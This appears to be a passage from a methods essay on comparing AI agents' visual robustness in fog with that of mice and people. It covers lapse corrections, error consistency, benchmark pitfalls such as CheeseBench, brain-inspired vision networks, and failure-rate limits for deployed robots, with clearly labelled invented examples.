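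An average over all trials can hide learning during the test. If a mouse starts at 50% success in fog and improves steadily to 86% with practice, its average is 68%, but only the 50% measures how it handles an unfamiliar condition. Testers should therefore report success by trial number and compare the agent with the mouse's first few trials. This takes many animals, because each one provides only a few early trials. Three mice with ten early fog trials each provide only 30 trials, and an 80% success rate on those has a 95% Wilson interval from 63% to 90%.

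Testers could also withhold the reward in perturbed trials, but a thirsty mouse might then stop trying in those trials. Or they could let the agent learn too, giving it the same number of rewarded trials as the mouse in each condition. That compares how quickly the two adapt rather than how well they handle a condition the first time they see it.

Animals and agents should also be selected in the same way. The International Brain Laboratory, a group of neuroscience laboratories with a shared training procedure, reports in *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* that 206 mice started training on its task and 140 reached proficiency. A score from those 140 mice should be compared with a score from agent training runs that passed the same criterion. Comparing three expert mice with the best of many submitted agents favours the agent, while comparing them with every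 training run, including the failed ones, favours the mice.

The choice of perturbations can also favour one side. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) re-examined earlier researchers' finding that people's recognition of small pieces cut from photographs collapsed when a piece became slightly smaller, while a machine's hardly changed. The earlier researchers had chosen the pieces at the point where people began to fail. When Funke and colleagues chose pieces at the point where the machine began to fail, its recognition collapsed too. Similarly, perturbations picked because mice can handle them would make agents look worse than they would on perturbations chosen without looking at either side's scores.

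### Choosing between absolute success and retention

In an invented example, a mouse succeeds in 75% of clear trials and 68% of foggy ones, while an agent succeeds in 97% and 80%.

| | Clear | Fog | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, observed | 75% | 68% | 91% |
| Agent | 97% | 80% | 82% |
| Mouse, if 20% of its trials are lapses | 94% | 85% | 91% |

The agent's absolute success in fog is 12 points higher than the mouse's, but the mouse has higher retention, meaning it loses less of its clear score. Someone who needs the target reached in fog should prefer the agent, whatever its retention, while someone studying how much fog disrupts vision has more reason to look at retention. A tester who picks the measure after seeing the scores can therefore make either one come out ahead.

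With 250 trials per condition for the mouse and 100 for the agent, roughly the numbers in the foraging competition, the agent's lead in fog is statistically significant ($z \approx 2.4$), but the mouse's lead in retention is not ($z \approx 1.2$). Retention is a ratio of two uncertain scores, so it takes more trials to measure precisely.

### Correcting for lapses

A lapse is a failed trial caused by inattention or low motivation. *Encoding priors in the brain* (2021), which models mouse decisions with a trial-and-error learner, notes that mice can get distracted on very long trials. It argues that a learner without such internal states would significantly outperform mice on a simple task. Some of an agent's lead over a mouse may therefore come from the mouse's lapses rather than from a difference in vision.

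If a share $\lambda$ of the mouse's trials are lapses, and lapses are equally common in clear air and fog, then

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}}}{1-\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 20\%$, the mouse's score becomes $0.75/0.8 = 94\%$ in clear air and $0.68/0.8 = 85\%$ in fog. The mouse now scores five points higher than the agent in fog, but still three points lower in clear air. Its retention stays at 91% because the correction divides both scores by the same number.

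The correction puts the animal ahead of the agent in fog only if $\lambda$ is above 15%, since $0.68/0.85$ is exactly the agent's 80%. The rate can't be above 25%, or the animal's corrected clear score would exceed 100%. At 25%, the animal's corrected fog score is 91%, the same as its retention, so retention amounts to a lapse correction that assumes every failure in clear air was a lapse of attention.

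The formula applies only when a distracted animal always fails. In a task with two choices, a distracted animal would still be right half the time by luck. If a mouse is distracted in 20% of such trials and scores 75% overall, its score when attentive is $(0.75-0.10)/0.80 = 81\%$, rather than the 94% the formula gives.

To estimate the lapse rate, testers can mix in trials that are too easy to fail for visual reasons, such as a target directly in front of the mouse in clear air. Most failures on those trials are probably lapses. The easy trials need to be spread through the whole session because motivation changes. Schneider and colleagues ended each imaging session when the mice had drunk enough and were running less, usually after 150 to 300 trials. If most of the foggy trials came near the end of a session, the fog score would also reflect the mice becoming less thirsty.

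Even a sensible estimate of the lapse rate may be too imprecise to show whether the mouse or the agent does better in fog in this example. If the mouse fails 20 of 100 easy trials, the Wilson interval for its lapse rate is 13% to 29%. With the rate capped at 25%, the mouse's corrected fog score could be anywhere from 78% to 91%, a range that includes the agent's 80%. Allowing for uncertainty in the mouse's uncorrected score of 68% would widen the range further.

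A bigger difficulty is that lapses may depend on what the animal sees. In *Lapses in Perceptual Decisions Reflect Exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) found that lapses in rats varied with the stimulus in a way that inattention could not explain. They argue that the rats were sometimes deliberately trying out an uncertain option. If fog makes a mouse less certain, its lapse rate may rise in fog, and a rate measured in clear air would be too low. In the example, a rise from 20% to 27.5% would account for the whole drop in the mouse's score. Whether such a rise counts as a failure of robustness depends on the question, but a mouse that gives up because the view is poor still hasn't reached the target.

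Deleting trials in which the mouse barely moved is risky. Some of those mice were probably not trying, but others may have stopped because they couldn't find the target in the fog, and deleting their trials would remove real failures. The tester should set the rule for handling lapses in advance, apply it without knowing each trial's visual condition, and publish the uncorrected scores beside the corrected ones.

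### Comparing errors trial by trial

A fair comparison needs matched exposure, as a study of people and image classifiers shows. *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested both on pictures degraded in 12 ways. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing, and chose from 16 categories. Networks trained on a particular degradation beat people on it but often did badly on others. For instance, training on scattered black and white pixels didn't prepare a network for another kind of noise, though the two look similar to a person. Testing only the degradation used in training would have made the networks seem more robust than people.

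Two systems with the same score may also fail on different trials. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure this with error consistency. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of trials on which both succeed or both fail, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be their success rates. If their errors were unrelated, the expected agreement would be

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

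and error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A $\kappa$ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the two always succeed and fail together. If the mouse succeeds on 68% of trials in fog and the agent on 80%, they would agree on 60.8% of trials by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, $\kappa$ is about 0.23. Because their success rates differ, they can agree on at most 88% of trials, so $\kappa$ can't be higher than 0.69.

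Geirhos and colleagues found that networks with quite different designs made very similar errors, but that these errors matched people's only slightly more than expected by chance. A year later, *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (2021) compared 52 networks with people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best networks, most of which had trained on very large collections, matched or exceeded people's accuracy. Their errors had become more like people's but still clearly differed. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2024), Jaini, Clark and Geirhos used image-generating models to classify pictures and reported the closest match to human errors up to that time. Accuracy on altered pictures therefore no longer reliably distinguishes people from the best classifiers, and the pattern of errors is more informative.

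Calculating $\kappa$ requires results from both systems on the same trials, so two separate success rates are not enough. The foraging competition tested agents on randomly generated trials. To compare errors, the organisers would have to give an agent the target positions and scenery that a mouse faced. Even then, the mouse's lapses would lower $\kappa$. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of trials, and a mouse would succeed and fail on the same ones, except that it also lapses at random in 20% of trials. The mouse then succeeds in 64% of trials, and $\kappa$ is 0.62 even though the lapses are the only difference between the two. Comparing the mouse with a second mouse, or with itself on repeated trials, would show how high a value is realistic.

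### When similar scores come from different behaviour

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared mice with a simulated agent at avoiding a predator. Eight thirsty mice crossed a six-sided arena with obstacles to reach water, while a robot chased them and blew air at any mouse it caught. The agent crossed a simulated copy of the arena at a speed scaled to the mice's average. It gained a point for reaching the goal and lost one for being caught.

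| | Mice | Agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 86% | About 80% | Not stated |
| Runs in which it waited near the start | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average length of a run, in steps | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | n/a | 20.9% | 86.1% |

The mice and the agent had similar success rates but behaved very differently. The mice often waited at the entrance, and about 70% of their paths followed the walls. The agent went almost straight to the goal and never followed a wall. To make it more cautious, Han and colleagues multiplied the penalties in its training memory by 200. They also discouraged it from entering situations where its possible actions had widely different expected results.

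The 20.9% overlap measures only whether the mice and the agent had been to the same places, not how often or in what order. Mice visited 77% of the arena and the agent 21.3%, so the agent could have covered at most 28% of the places mice visited. The overlap may therefore be low largely because the agent explored so little. Paths can also differ when the overlap is high. The modified agent reached 86.1%, but mice still kept closer to the walls than it did.

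The agent may have taken risks because its scoring made them worthwhile. This is a simpler explanation than the one Han and colleagues give, that the agent lacked an instinct for self-preservation. They set the penalty for capture equal to the reward for reaching the goal because the air and the water are both mild stimuli, but a mouse may dislike the air far more than it likes a drop of water. A fair comparison of caution would have to match the incentives, for instance by testing several penalties to find one at which the agent gives up as much speed for safety as a mouse does.

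The mice and the agent also worked in different environments, one physical and one simulated. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, call the lack of a common platform for animals and computer models a fundamental roadblock to comparing them. The foraging experiment avoids this problem because its mice and agents acted in the same virtual landscape.

A measure of movement can change a ranking between agents too. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) tested robot policies on long simulated tasks and found that π0.5 succeeded more often than another model, VLANeXt, under four kinds of perturbation, but its movements also became jerkier by a larger amount under each one. Measuring movement only in successful runs can also mislead. Several perturbations made the successful runs more alike, possibly because a robot that fumbled its grip could no longer recover in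 time to succeed. If fog had the same effect on mice, their successful paths would look more alike even though the mice failed more often, so a comparison of paths should include failed trials.

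## What an animal's or a person's score can and cannot justify

In the invented example above, a mouse reached the target in 68% of foggy trials and an agent in 80%. Even if the comparison was fair and both figures are right, each of these conclusions needs a premise beyond the two scores: that the foggy task is solvable, that the agent is ready for use, that the agent has reached the limit of what is possible, or that the mouse coped with something new.

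### An animal's success as proof that the task is solvable

If a mouse finds the target in fog by looking and not by luck, its view must have contained enough information to find it. Luck hardly helps in the foraging task. The target is 5.5° wide and placed at random within 60°, so a mouse that ran straight ahead with its eyes shut would hit it in about 9% of trials, far below a score of 68%.

The argument also assumes that the agent receives at least the information the mouse used, which is easier to dispute. An article in The Conversation calls human drivers the "ultimate proof of concept" for robot cars in bad conditions, but their success shows only that the task is possible with human eyes and experience. Schneider and colleagues answer that biological eyes have lower resolution and precision than modern cameras, and they infer that the animals' advantage must come from how the brain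 processes images.

Whether a visual task can be solved in fog depends on the processing and on the sensor, including properties other than its resolution and precision. Brown University (2026) describes a camera whose pixels report only changes in brightness. A neural network used the camera's output to reconstruct moving objects hidden in drifting fog or cloudy water, and the best reconstructions had a structural similarity of 96% to the real objects. According to the university, the technique can reveal objects that standard cameras miss.

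If the tester has ruled out help from a mouse's wider view, its success is good evidence that the agent's task is solvable. A specialist model trained in the test fog avoids this problem because it uses the same images as the agent. A mouse's failure proves little, since the mouse may have poor eyesight or not be thirsty.

### Matching the animal as a standard for use

Matching a mouse's robustness doesn't show that an agent is robust enough to use, because the mouse's failure rate may be unacceptable in the agent's job. A mouse can fail 30% of trials and still qualify as an expert. It loses only a few microlitres of water each time it fails, but a robot's failure may injure someone.

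An operator can work out the acceptable failure rate from the harm. Suppose a delivery robot makes $N$ trips a year in fog, a share $h$ of its failures cause serious harm, and the operator will accept at most $B$ serious failures a year. The failure rate $q$ must then satisfy

$$q \le \frac{B}{N h}$$

If a robot makes 2,000 trips a year, one in ten of its failures causes serious harm, and the limit is one serious failure a year, then $q$ can be at most 0.5%. A robot that failed as often as a barely qualified mouse would fail 600 times a year, and 60 of those failures would cause serious harm. If its failures never harmed anyone, the same rate might only be annoying.

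There is a better case for using a person's score. If an agent crashes less often than the driver it replaces, there will be fewer crashes, even if the agent is far from perfect. This is a good reason to compare the agent with the person it would replace, on the same roads and in the same weather. But the comparison can show only that the agent would be an improvement, and people may reasonably demand more.

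Two groups with the same failure rate can also differ in how many of their failures happen at once. Suppose 500 drivers each make a serious mistake on 1% of mornings, independently of one another. On an average morning, five of them do. Now suppose 500 cars run the same software, which fails only in a kind of fog that occurs on 1% of mornings. The average is still five failures a morning, but all 500 cars fail on the same mornings. Emergency services that can handle about five failures each morning could not handle 500 at once.

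### The animal as an upper limit

An agent might do better than an animal from the same input, even though evolution has had a very long time to improve vision. The best image classifiers already match or exceed people's accuracy on many kinds of altered pictures. An animal's eyes and brain also have to serve many purposes besides the tested task, and mouse vision is blurrier than even the foraging agent's small image.

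Some of the mouse's failures are lapses, so its score understates its ability, and the limit on performance could lie above that score. Correcting for lapses gives a better estimate of what the mouse can do, but not of the best that any system could do. As long as the agent scores lower than the mouse in a fair test, the gap suggests that the agent can improve. Once the agent scores higher, the mouse's score doesn't indicate how much further the agent could improve.

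It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has overtaken an animal. In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) turned nine classic rodent experiments into grid worlds and tested 13 language models on them. The models read text maps instead of camera images, so their scores don't measure performance in fog. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 86.7%, while the rodent reference is 78.9%.

No rodent took these tests, however. Bugaud estimated the reference values from published learning curves, and had to convert measures such as the length of a swimming path into success or failure. He warns readers to treat the results as "order-of-magnitude reference points". For the task in which a rat must cross to another compartment after a warning signal to avoid a shock, the reference value of 70% comes from rats that had exercised, but sedentary rats scored only about 53%. The rodent values also describe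 animals after several training sessions, whereas the models had no training on the tasks.

The way Bugaud calculated the overall scores further weakens the model's lead. For each experiment, a model's score is its best result from three ways of drawing the map, with ten trials for each. A model with a true success rate of 80% under all three would average about 90% by this method. Using only the standard map lowers the models' scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, which would put Claude Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, a range that includes the rodent reference.

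### Whether the condition was new to the animal

An animal trained only in clear air may already be adapted to fog, so coping with fog does not show that it has generalised to something new. A mouse's ancestors, for example, foraged at dusk, in mist and among leaves, and those with visual systems suited to such conditions were more likely to survive. The mouse has also experienced dim light in its own life.

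Evolutionary familiarity differs from training. A mouse inherits a visual system, not memories of fog, and must still apply that system to a virtual landscape it has never seen. One could also compare evolution to the pretraining that many agents receive. An engineer who wants to copy a working design needn't care whether it came from evolution or learning. But the origin matters for the broader claim that animals cope well with *any* unfamiliar change, because animals that succeed in fog may be able to cope only with changes their species has met before.

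Research on speed perception is consistent with this doubt. In the driving study by Pretto and colleagues, people overestimated their speed, which is the safer error, in realistic fog but not when visibility fell equally at all distances. Max Planck Society's *Foggy perception slows us down* compares the second condition to driving with a uniformly fogged windscreen. But familiarity may not be the reason for the difference. Medical Xpress (2012) reports the researchers' explanation that real fog hides the centre of the view more than the edges. That could bias perceived speed even in someone who had never seen fog.

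A stronger test would add artificial perturbations that are new to both the mouse and the agent. One option is to invert brightness, so that a pixel with value $x$ becomes $255-x$. This keeps every edge and shape but gives the landscape dark skies and pale shadows, which no mouse has met in nature. Some training programs invert images as augmentation, so the tester must check that the agent's did not. The tester should also adjust the strength of each perturbation until the specialists trained in each one score about equally well. Otherwise, a lower score might only mean that the artificial condition was harder.

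The table shows two possible results from such an experiment, with invented numbers.

| | Fog | Inverted brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 60% | 55% |
| Mouse, if familiarity explains its lead | 80% | 55% |
| Mouse, if it copes well with new changes in general | 80% | 75% |

In the first case, the mouse's 20-point lead disappears in the artificial condition, and in the second it stays the same. With 100 trials for each score, the change in the first case would be barely significant ($z \approx 2.1$). Only the first few trials count as new to a mouse, so with ten trials per mouse, the experiment would need at least ten mice. It would also need several artificial perturbations, because a mouse might have trouble with inverted brightness for reasons unrelated to novelty.

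### Networks that imitate early vision

Some researchers build parts of the visual system into a network instead of comparing scores. They reason that brains are robust, so a network that works more like a brain should be too. If this reasoning were reliable, a developer could point to a network's resemblance to a brain and do less testing.

One such network, VOneNet, dates from 2020. Champalimaud Foundation's *Building an AI that “sees” like we do* (2025) traces it to Tiago Marques's work at MIT. The network's first stage imitates the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Its filters respond to stripes of particular widths and orientations. Their settings are based on biological measurements and stay fixed while the rest of the network learns.

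In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) added an earlier stage that imitates the retina and the relay between the eye and the cortex. This stage measures each point's brightness relative to its surroundings, and part of it also adjusts for local contrast. They call the combined network EVNet and presented it at NeurIPS in 2025. In the 2024 version, they added each stage to two ordinary classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG16, and tested them on small pictures with the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C. The table shows the relative gain in average accuracy over the ordinary classifier.

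| Stage added | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (VOneNet) | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Retina | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Both (EVNet) | 18.1% | 20.7% |

These are relative gains. If an ordinary network classified 30% of the corrupted pictures correctly, a gain of 18.1% would raise that to about 35%. EVNets were slightly worse on clean pictures, with 96% to 97% of the ordinary networks' accuracy. The averages don't show the worst case, which depended on the classifier. Of the corruptions, EVNet did worst on blur when built on ResNet18, but best on blur when built on VGG16.

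Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2024) at the University of Valencia imitated another feature of the brain, divisive normalisation, in which the activity of neighbouring cells reduces each cell's response. In *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?*, they added four divisive normalisation layers to a network that labels each pixel of a street scene as road, car, building and so on, and trained ten copies of each version. The scores below are intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. A perfect score is 1.

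| Test images | Ordinary, clear training | Normalised, clear training | Ordinary, clear and foggy training | Normalised, clear and foggy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Light fog | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium fog | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Heavy fog | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Night | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The brain-inspired layers helped in every condition, and most in heavy fog. Hernández Cámara (2026) described this work for general readers in *Self-driving cars struggle to see at night or in fog*. The full text, reprinted by the blog Mundo Quatro Rodas (2026), gives the improvement as more than 20% "even in fog or complete darkness". That is correct as a relative gain in heavy fog and at night, but the score in heavy fog rose only from 0.40 to 0.48, far below the 0.77 in clear weather. The night images were taken on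 Swiss streets, not in complete darkness. The "heavy" fog, with a visibility of 150 m, is much thinner than the fog in which ADAC's test cars had trouble.

Hernández Cámara presents imitating biology as an alternative to training on images of every road condition. But training on foggy images raised the ordinary network's score in heavy fog to 0.77, a gain more than four times as large. Fog was then no longer unseen, so the night images are a fairer test of generalisation. The ordinary network also gained more on those from foggy training (0.24 to 0.34) than from normalisation (0.24 to 0.29). Using both gave the best results. All these networks label still images, so the scores don't measure how a car using them would drive.

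### Brain or useful filter

A network might become more robust because it resembles a brain, or because the added stage happens to be a useful image filter. A little algebra shows why a filter could be enough in fog. Take a small patch of the image in which everything is at the same distance, and let $t = e^{-\beta d}$ be the share of contrast that remains there. The fog formula becomes $I = tJ + (1-t)A$. Fog therefore multiplies the patch's standard deviation by $t$. Subtracting the patch's average brightness and dividing by its standard deviation gives

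$$\frac{I-\bar I}{s_I} = \frac{t\,(J-\bar J)}{t\,s_J} = \frac{J-\bar J}{s_J}$$

The fog cancels out completely, without any reference to a brain, but in practice the division amplifies the sensor's noise. Where 21% of the contrast remains, the noise becomes about five times as large relative to the object, so the filter can't recover details that the noise has hidden.

Divisive normalisation does part of this. In the Valencia network, a cell's response $z$ becomes

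$$y = \frac{z}{b + \sum_s w_s |z_s|}$$

where the sum runs over neighbouring responses, and the network learns the constant $b$ and the weights $w_s$. Suppose $z=5$, $b=1$ and the weighted sum is 10, so that $y = 0.45$ in clear air. If fog reduces all the responses to 21% of their clear values, $y$ falls only to 0.34, or 75% of its clear value. The network learns these numbers from street scenes, and nothing in its training requires them to match those of a real brain. The improvement in fog is therefore weak evidence that resembling a brain is what matters.

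*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that V1-style stages improve robustness only if they match real neurons. This may be true of such stages, but robustness in general doesn't require a model of the brain, since training on foggy images made the Valencia network more robust without one.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* because they tested a filter explanation directly. They studied classifiers trained to make their internal activity resemble recordings from the human visual cortex. These classifiers were more robust to adversarial changes than ordinary ones. Classifiers trained to match random signals, or recordings for other pictures, did not gain this advantage, so the content of the recordings mattered.

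The more robust classifiers also relied more on a medium level of detail that people use to recognise objects, and the rank correlation between this preference and robustness was 0.98. But when Shao and colleagues trained networks directly to prefer that level of detail, robustness did not improve and sometimes fell. Training them to prefer coarser detail gave only modest gains. The brain recordings therefore seem to supply something that these simple preferences do not, although nobody has yet identified it. The experiment tested tiny adversarial changes, so the result may not apply to fog.

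Filters may explain most of the gains in fog, while brain recordings may help more against adversarial changes. Researchers could test this by comparing a biological stage with an ordinary contrast filter and with a copy of that stage with shuffled settings, all under the same held-out conditions. Whatever the cause, measuring how brain-like an agent is can't replace testing its robustness. Shao and colleagues found that a property can be almost perfectly correlated with robustness without producing it. In the foraging competition, the neural alignment scores were too close together to separate robust agents from fragile ones. Even a perfect copy of a mouse's visual system might fail as often as a mouse does.

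### Reference points that need no animal

An agent's score in fog can be compared with its own score in clear air, a simple baseline's score, the best score possible from the same images, and the score the job requires. The table shows these comparisons for the agent that succeeds in 80% of foggy trials, using the operator's 0.5% failure limit from the delivery example. The specialist's score is invented.

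| Reference point | Score | What it shows about the agent's 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own score in clear air | 97% | Fog costs it 17 points |
| An agent that runs straight ahead without looking | 9% | Most of its success depends on vision |
| A specialist trained in the fog | 90% | At least another ten points are possible |
| The score the job requires | 99.5% | It fails 40 times as often as the operator can accept |

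Of these, the clear score takes the least extra work to get, since the tester needs it anyway. Comparing the fog score with it shows how much the fog lowers performance, but not whether a better agent could avoid that loss.

A simple baseline shows how much of a score can be achieved without skill. In CheeseBench, the best openly available model scored 68.0%, which is 86% of the rodent reference, but an agent that moved at random scored 38.0%. The model therefore closed only 73% of the gap between the random agent and the rodents. A single baseline can also mislead. A simple learner that stores the value of each action in a table averaged 31.2%, less than the random agent, yet it succeeded in every trial of the shock-avoidance task.

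Simple programs can also reveal flaws in a test. In CheeseBench's version of a water maze, the text map shows the supposedly hidden platform as a symbol. A path-finding program that read the symbol succeeded every time, so a high score on this task does not require spatial learning. A rodent baseline could not have exposed this flaw, because rodents do not use the text map.

The best score possible from the images is the hardest to find. The specialist's 90% is a lower bound, because a better specialist might score higher. Physics can sometimes supply an upper bound. If the fog formula showed that the target stays invisible throughout 5% of trials, an agent that ran straight ahead in those trials and solved all the others would succeed about 95.5% of the time. The best possible score would then be between 90% and about 95.5%.

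In this example, further training could not bring the agent up to the required 99.5%, so the operator would need a different sensor, more time for each trip, or a rule that keeps the robot indoors in thick fog. Neither the agent's lead over the mouse nor its retention would have shown this.

The table below matches each kind of decision to a reference point.

| Decision | Suitable reference point | Use of an animal's or a person's score |
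|---|---|---|
| Research diagnosis: why does the agent fail? | Its clear score, to measure the harm done by the perturbation, and a specialist, to check that the images contain enough information | Success can show that the task is solvable, if the animal or person had no extra information, and differences in errors can suggest what to study next |
| Comparison of agents: which one is more robust? | The other agents' scores on the same trials and held-out conditions, with a simple baseline to show how much luck contributes | Not needed for the ranking |
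| Approval for use: does it fail rarely enough? | The failure rate the job permits, compared with the upper confidence limit on the agent's failure rate in its worst condition | A person's failure rate in the same job can serve as a minimum standard if the agent would replace that person, but a mouse's cannot |
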